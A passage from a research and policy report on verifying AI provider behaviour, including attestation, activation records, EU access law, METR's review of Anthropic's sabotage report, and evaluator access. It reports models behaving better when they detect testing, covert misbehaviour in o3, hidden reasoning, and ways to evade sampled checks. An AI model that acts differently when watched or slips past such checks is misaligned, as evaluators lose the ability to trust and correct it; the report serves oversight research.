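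3. The chip signs the software's hash and the public key with a secret key that nobody can extract. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The researcher checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, compares the hash with published source code, and encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.
5. The software hashes the weights as it loads them and checks them against the commitment.

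The program has to be public, but the weights can stay private. Cai and colleagues built such an endpoint and measured Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip:

| | Requests at once | Without enclave | With enclave | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% slower |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% slower |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
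| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

They consider the last row the most relevant to providers, who serve many customers at once and charge by the token. They judge enclaves the most robust defence against substitution and see adoption as the main obstacle, since providers must have suitable hardware and agree to offer attestations. The test used a small model on one chip, so it doesn't show how much overhead attestation would add for a frontier model spread over many chips.

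Researchers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of known attack on enclaves. However, an attestation identifies the loaded software, so users can reject versions with known flaws. Song notes that attestation of this kind doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from those two companies, so attested Nvidia servers would cover only part of its traffic.

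### Activation records

A method that takes less computation is for the provider to save some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering. Anyone who holds the weights can later run the same text through the model and compare the activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves the 128 largest activations of the last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes, whereas the full activations would take 262 kilobytes. Checking is faster than answering because the verifier already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once.

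The verifier can't demand an exact match, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order can change with the chip, the software and the number of simultaneous requests. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with randomness turned off, gave 80 different answers. Comparing hashes of the activations would therefore reject honest providers, since a single different digit changes the hash. Fixed software on fixed hardware can remove the variation, but providers use a variety of software and hardware.

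TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest activations, because rounding disturbs them least, and allows up to 38 of them to differ in rough size. When the model was run honestly on different chips and programs, at most 28 differed. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they tested only a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, which can't rule out a small error rate. The test only narrowly distinguished 8-bit from 16-bit models, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be harder to detect.

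*DiFR* describes a similar record that saves a few random combinations of all the activations. A checker can use it to tell a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly after two tokens, and it takes 25% to 75% less space than earlier methods need.

Neither record proves that the model wrote the text. A provider could write the answer with another model, run the finished text through the genuine one and store the resulting activations. *DiFR* argues that this removes most of the saving from using a cheaper model, because the provider still has to run the expensive one. That would deter a provider that wants to save money, but not one that wants to weaken certain answers and is willing to pay for the extra pass.

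*DiFR*'s token check, which relies on synchronised seeds, closes this gap. For each possible token $i$, let $\ell_i$ be the model's score, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ a random number generated from the shared seed. The software picks the token with the highest total, so the verifier can measure how far the provider's token $c$ falls short:

$$d = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

If the best total is 5.30, rounding could explain why the provider chose a token with 5.28, but almost certainly not one with 3.10. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, so the provider has little freedom to write something else. The verifier still needs 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect small changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits. For one Qwen3 model, the standard version of the test couldn't distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when honest providers used different chips.

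These records work for a closed model only if someone outside the provider holds the weights, such as the custodian proposed for deposited copies.

### What the evidence has to cover

A valid proof or attestation covers only what the provider committed to. If the provider committed only to the weights, a system using any of the methods Anthropic listed for its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 could still pass the check.

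| Left out of the commitment | Change that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| System prompt and other added text | An instruction to keep the answer general |
| The program that runs the weights | A steering vector, or a fine-tuned add-on beside the original weights |
| Classifier and router | A choice between a normal and a weakened version under one product name |
| Rules for choosing tokens and stopping | Picking the worst of several answers, or cutting one short |

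Existing systems differ in what they cover. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check how the provider sampled the tokens, and a truncated answer passes as a complete, shorter one. FlashProve-Next commits to hidden prompts, number formats and the sampling rule but leaves external classifiers out of its first version.

A sampled proof can miss steering even when the commitment covers the whole program. Suppose a steering vector makes one in 64 pieces of the computation wrong. Checking 105 random samples would miss the error 19% of the time. The provider can privately change a random number in its commitment to get new samples, so it would need about five attempts on average to get a set that misses the error. Song excludes small changes of this kind from the guarantee. A proof of every step, like Sable's, would catch the steering.

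Even if a provider commits to everything, the commitment doesn't reveal what the configuration does, so someone also has to read it. Suppose the committed program steers the model away from detail whenever a classifier detects AI research. Each weakened answer would still have a valid proof, because the program ran exactly as committed. Cai and colleagues' enclave runs a published program that anyone can read. The prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the enclave, so a classifier that reads it must also run inside, where the attestation covers it. The provider could still treat accounts differently before their requests reach the enclave.

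Proof from a research endpoint also doesn't show which model other people are using. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer could swap versions between a test and public release. To rule this out, ordinary endpoints have to prove that their model has the same hash as the one on the research endpoint. Schnabl and colleagues' design does this by giving each user an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model's hash and its audit result. The hash goes into a public log, which makes it harder for a developer to show researchers one hash and customers another.

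If customers could request proofs, they could check a single answer they suspected, whereas a statistical test needs many altered answers to find a rare intervention. A provider that refused to supply a proof would at least draw attention to the request.

### Keeping test questions from the provider

Evaluators, like providers, have information they need to keep private. If a provider sees the questions in a private test, it can train on them or recognise them next time, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues call the need to protect both sides "mutual privacy". Evaluators usually send their questions to the provider's servers and have to trust its promise not to keep them. ARC Prize declined to run its private test on Fable 5 for this reason.

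Zero-knowledge proofs hide the provider's weights from the evaluator, but the provider still sees the questions because it computes the answers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that ZkAudit also assumes the model's owner can see the whole audit. A hardware enclave can hide each party's material from the other. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the provider sends encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and grading code. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result, and signs it together with the hashes of the model and the test.

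This protection has drawbacks. The provider can't watch for misuse during the test, and its staff can't suggest better ways to test the model. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic employees who felt they could have helped an outside evaluator find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the evaluator's approach. The provider also has to trust that the auditor's code can't extract the weights, which is why the protocol confines that code and releases only an overall result. If someone breaks into the enclave, both sides' secrets may leak.

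Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit version on a graphics chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. The paper's text gives 21.7 times, which matches its prices for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable graphics chip to cost about five times as much as ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues describe an earlier enclave trial that could only run benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

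### What is in use

Activation records have been used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model on computers owned by many people, some of whom might return fake work to collect a reward. Validators use TOPLOC to recheck the work up to 100 times faster than a computer can produce it. They need to check only a random sample of batches, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will pick. The validators have the model's weights, which a closed provider would not share.

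Anyone can also use *DiFR*'s token check on hosts of open-weight models without a shared seed by turning randomness off. Nvidia sells chips with enclaves, but Cai and colleagues' endpoint and Schnabl and colleagues' audit were research projects. The proof systems are also prototypes, and Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on another company's open-weight model, not on Claude. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits and sampled checks or enclaves for heavy traffic. Full proofs take at least 40 times the original computation, so proving every answer would be hard to justify. According to *NanoZK* (2026), only contracts currently deter a provider from substituting another model.

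## Legal duties, contracts and inspection

Few providers will prove which model answered a request, or let an outsider search for missing records, unless someone can make them. European law now gives researchers a right to certain platform data and lets the European Commission demand information about AI models. Most other access depends on what the provider agrees to.

### Article 40 and its delegated act

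Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, two routes to data from the largest platforms and search engines. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains both. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, usually through a research API. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets the researchers and then orders the platform to supply internal data.

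The rules for the second route are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. Each platform must publish and regularly update a catalogue of the data researchers can request. The catalogue need not be exhaustive, so researchers can also request data it leaves out, but they can't rely on it to check whether a platform holds particular data. For example, if a platform says it has no list of the posts it demoted during an election, the absence of such a list from the catalogue doesn't confirm this. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that neither the researcher nor the coordinator has much opportunity to verify such an objection.

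The platform has to substantiate its claim, and the coordinator can at least ask for more information or consult independent experts. Commercial interests don't justify an automatic refusal. The Commission has stronger powers under other articles of the Digital Services Act, including the power to inspect a platform and order access to its databases and algorithms. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act, and up to 1% for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

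The delegated act's documentation rules would have helped in some of the earlier cases. Platforms must give vetted researchers whatever they need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. If a document would expose a serious weakness in the service, the platform must tell the coordinator and, where possible, offer a substitute. Platforms also can't impose deletion rules that hinder the research, unless the coordinator's request includes them, so a vetted researcher could keep an earlier copy of a dataset. Bailey and colleagues had no earlier copy of Facebook's URLs dataset and could not tell what Facebook had changed in it.

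No article of the delegated act sets a standard for how complete or accurate the delivered data must be. The platform has three working days to notify the coordinator that it has provided access, but nobody has to test the data. Data quality comes up mainly in the act's preamble, as a possible justification for requesting data that researchers could otherwise get only from an unreliable source. An audit that finds faults in a research API could therefore help someone get the same data by the vetted route.

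Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable*. They have up to 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide each one, so outsiders have had little time to audit data obtained this way.

### The cases against X, TikTok and Meta

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures in researcher access. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, list four such failures:

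- X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly.
- Its process for reviewing applications was deficient.
- It limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long.
- Its terms banned researchers from collecting data independently.

None of these is a finding that X's data had undeclared gaps or wrong values, though tight quotas can also leave a researcher with incomplete data.

In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access, faster screening and an independent audit, and has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan. The board of national coordinators judged the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

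Bekavac and Palmieri worry that the auditor will check only procedures. Suppose X approves every eligible applicant within a week, but its API returns only half of the public posts. An auditor who only counted approvals would pass X, but one who took 1,000 posts from users' feeds, confirmed that they were still public, and looked them up through the API would find about 500 missing. This test is feasible, since Bekavac had already compared Instagram's and TikTok's research tools with users' feeds in this way, although he is recommending his own method. X's past conduct gives some grounds for the worry, since it changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits that the Digital Services Act requires.

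The cases against TikTok and Meta deal more directly with faulty data. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced in October that both companies appeared to have denied researchers adequate access to public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the Commission's preliminary view that burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. If the Commission confirms this view, it will have treated poor data as part of a breach, and the audits of TikTok's API would be obvious evidence. The findings are not final, and the companies can contest them.

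Meta denies that it broke the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. TikTok argues that loosening its data safeguards for researchers could put the Digital Services Act in tension with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Commission has largely answered this for the vetted route, because the delegated act's preamble declares Article 40(4) a legal obligation for the purposes of the GDPR, which gives platforms a lawful basis for sharing personal data. But the findings against TikTok and Meta concern the separate route for public data. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X raised confidentiality concerns on that route while selling equivalent access for $5,000 a month. The sales undermine X's claim that the data were too sensitive for researchers, but they don't show that sharing the data was lawful.

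Neither case has led to a fine. In December 2025, the Commission was still investigating researcher access at TikTok, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. It is unclear whether the complaint about researcher access at Meta is still open. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made some of Meta's promises binding, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes only promises about reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions. The Commission also closed two parts of the case, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, whose list of the parts that continue doesn't mention data access for researchers. By early December, the Commission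 had fined only Temu, AliExpress and X under the Digital Services Act, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

### The AI Act's powers

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, so it gives independent researchers no right to query or inspect a model. The Commission has such powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has been able to use them since 2 August 2026.

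Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a general-purpose AI model's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate the model. The office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

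Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to an Article 91 request or refuses access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The Commission can impose these fines only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is enough, so the Commission doesn't have to prove concealment. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that every customer gets the same snapshot, but a routing fault sends some of them an older one. The developer can't be fined if it had no reasonable way of noticing the fault, but it may have been negligent if it never checked.

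But Article 101 penalises false answers to the Commission, not to researchers. A misleading sentence in a system card isn't a reply to an Article 91 request, so the Commission would first have to put the question to the developer. Researchers can help by reporting their own test results. If they reported that an endpoint's answers changed on a particular date, the AI Office could ask the developer about that date.

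If the AI Office ran an Article 92 evaluation through an ordinary API, the developer could recognise its account, as it could any other tester's. But the office could also use its access to source code to examine the routing program, or ask for matching hashes from the customers' endpoints.

### "Appropriate" access for evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the code doesn't specify what each involves. They propose three levels to match:

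| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information supplied | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers | System prompt, list of safeguards | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as log probabilities, and fine-tuning | Sampling settings, filter thresholds | Significant gains in ability |
| AL3 | Full internals, including activations | Full internal test reports, direct access to classifiers | Step changes in ability |

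The extra information at AL2 and AL3 would make several problems with safeguards easier to detect. An evaluator who knows a filter's threshold can work out which requests it is likely to affect, and one with direct access to the classifier can run test questions through it before sending them to the model.

Charnock and colleagues recognise that a model may change during a long evaluation, but the lists they compiled don't include proof that the model under test is the one the public will get. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. A longer test gives evaluators time to rerun failed experiments, but it also leaves more time for the model to change before release. Rerunning a sample of the tests on the released version would largely resolve this conflict.

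Developers' main objection to giving evaluators access is security. An evaluator who sees log probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's architecture, and someone who tests several companies' models could carry one company's methods to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Developers' staff also have to spend time preparing access.

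Charnock and colleagues reply that auditors in other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, screening of personnel and secure document rooms. Evaluators can also analyse a model through an interface without receiving its weights. These precautions seem adequate for documents and log probabilities. The comparison with other industries is weaker for full access to a model's internals, because a theft could give a competitor the whole product.

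### How METR checked Anthropic's account

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a rare public account of an outside group examining a developer's confidential evidence. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful autonomous actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report in August 2025 and finished its review in October.

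METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide an ability relevant to its risk thresholds. Another was that METR knew of every special tool or setting needed to bring out the model's full abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

| Anthropic's evidence | METR's check | Result |
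|---|---|---|
| Checklist answers | Private interview with an employee who had not seen them | No substantial inconsistencies |
| Negligible training pressure on written reasoning | Request for details | Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible |
| Estimates of the computing power behind each model, adjusted for better methods | Request for details of the calculation | METR could not directly verify the estimates |
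| No staff reports of broken safety rules related to sabotage | Written question | Anthropic's statement only |
| Redactions in the public report | Comparison with the full text | Anthropic had marked every redaction |

The second row matters most. Anthropic's case depended partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide harmful plans on complex tasks. Training that penalises certain thoughts could teach a model to leave them out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that there had been very little training of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic found and reported the contrary evidence itself. A detailed follow-up question was enough to correct it, even though METR had no access to the training records.

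The interviews were much weaker evidence than METR had hoped. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also approach other employees, but it had interviewed only one employee by publication. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false and would say so, interviewing one of them at random would have a 20% chance of revealing it, and interviewing ten would have an 89% chance. Volunteers may also differ from colleagues who don't volunteer.

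METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, even though it couldn't verify the estimates, which were redacted for readers. It judged that the only other redactions that mattered to its assessment were some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR had other reasons for its conclusion, including its own tests of how long a task the models could complete. Because it disclosed that it couldn't verify the estimates, readers can discount the conclusion if they find those other reasons unconvincing.

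Anthropic reviewed the text before publication because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, but it made no changes. According to METR, both sides understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information rather than to approve conclusions, but this understanding was informal. METR also could not publish the checklist answers, so outsiders cannot compare them with later evidence.

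### Embedded evaluators and white-box access

An evaluator working inside a company could ask more follow-up questions of this kind. In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both promises were voluntary, and the companies still had to turn them into working arrangements.

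How much embedded evaluators can verify will depend on the terms of their access. Without access to the routing software, even an evaluator working in the company's offices could not tell whether ordinary customers get the model that outsiders tested. An evaluator who can read the live configuration, talk to any engineer and follow a model up to its release could notice a switch of models that neither a remote test nor a written question would reveal. Evaluators would also need to be able to publish unwelcome findings without losing their positions. Otherwise this would again be "independence by permission", as Michael Wagner called the academics' collaboration with Meta.

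Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives a different reason for letting evaluators see a model's internals. Even if a developer supplies the right model, it may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In experiments with OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Removing statements about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such statements lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

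Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal its awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview stated a suspicion of being tested in 0.8% of cases, while probes of its activations detected signs of it in 6.5%. Anthropic has suppressed this awareness in some models by steering their activations, and then found somewhat more misbehaviour of certain kinds. An outside evaluator who sees only prompts and answers can't repeat that experiment.

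Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff used to test a model, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it has an interest in better access, but compliance is easy to check against a system card that describes the internal tests. To guard against theft and protect confidentiality, Apollo suggests isolated testing environments, though it acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the technical details.

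### Pledges, change notices and contract terms

Most users will never get this level of access, so they rely on developers' public promises. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research group Forethought, argues that promises about how a developer trains a model aren't enough. For example, Anthropic's published constitution asks Claude to do its best or to be open about holding back. The safeguard that Anthropic briefly hid in Claude Fable 5 worked against this principle without changing the constitution, because it altered the model's answers after training.

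Forethought warns that a company could apply such changes to a single political party or person, and that governments could press companies to do so. It proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers to selected requests. They would also have to prominently disclose the interventions they do use, and employees could report violations. Alternatively, a company could publish a "system spec" that covers classifiers and other software as well as the model.

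A pledge like this doesn't make a hidden change easier to detect from outside, and Forethought itself describes the protection as rather weak. The pledge mainly affects employees and how the company can defend itself if someone finds out. An undisclosed change that the company could otherwise call an ordinary product decision would break its promise. The pledge wouldn't require a developer to mark each weakened answer if the developer had prominently announced that it weakens answers on that subject.

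Notices on individual answers can help people probe a safeguard, as Anthropic argued. A contract with a known researcher can get around this by giving that person information the provider doesn't give everyone. It could include terms such as these:

- **Identity.** The provider names the exact snapshot, the hash of its weights, the system prompt and the sampling settings.
- **Safeguards.** The provider lists each classifier active on the account and what happens when it flags a request.
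- **Records.** Each answer comes with the name of the model that produced it and a note of any intervention.
- **Change notices.** The provider announces planned changes two weeks ahead and reports emergency changes within a day.
- **Comparison.** The researcher may compare the research endpoint with ordinary accounts and keep copies of all the answers.
- **Publication.** The provider may remove confidential information but may not alter conclusions.

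The time limits are only examples. A provider can't wait two weeks to fix a security hole, but it can record when it made the fix so the researcher can separate results from before and after it. A notice would also have helped users of the Together AI endpoint that switched Mistral models.

The researcher would still have to test the endpoint to check that the provider kept to the contract, or ask for a term requiring the kinds of cryptographic proof and hardware attestation already described. But the contract makes the test result easier to interpret, because the provider can no longer say that it never promised a fixed model. Researchers would probably care less about money damages than about a right to rerun the study on the correct snapshot free of charge.

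A single university has little power to obtain these terms from a large developer, but governments have more because they are also customers. Apollo Research suggests using government purchasing standards for advanced AI to secure better access for evaluators, and the same standards could require change notices.

### Protection for scraping and independent testing

Audits of research APIs usually rely on scraping, which many platforms ban, so checking a provider's claims can break the provider's rules. The Commission counted X's scraping ban among the four access failures in its decision, which suggests that similar bans on other platforms may also conflict with Article 40(12).

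X has agreed to state in its terms that eligible researchers are not contractually prohibited from scraping public data. Bekavac and Palmieri note that this does not give researchers a right to scrape. X could still block their software by technical means, which would leave the promise with little value. Scraping also raises a privacy problem, because the people whose posts researchers collect have not agreed to take part. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that researchers can collect only publicly accessible data and follow the GDPR's safeguards.

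People who test AI models face similar restrictions. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven large developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. The developers' terms often prohibited safety research that bypassed a model's safeguards, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. The brief proposes a safe harbor, a commitment by developers not to punish people who test their models in good faith. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have such protection from many companies and legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

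Without protection for researchers, the best tests for hidden safeguards are among the riskiest for the tester. Someone who sends 100 requests on a restricted subject to see whether the answers get worse looks much like someone trying to defeat the safeguard. The provider could cite its terms to suspend the account, which would end the study.

Developers can object that attackers would also claim to be researchers. Registering researchers with the provider in advance would address this, but the provider would then know which accounts to treat well, making a comparison between research accounts and ordinary ones unreliable. As a compromise, researchers could register their plan and account details with an independent body, which would keep them sealed until the test ended. If the provider suspended an account or threatened legal action in the meantime, that body could confirm that the requests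 were part of a planned study.
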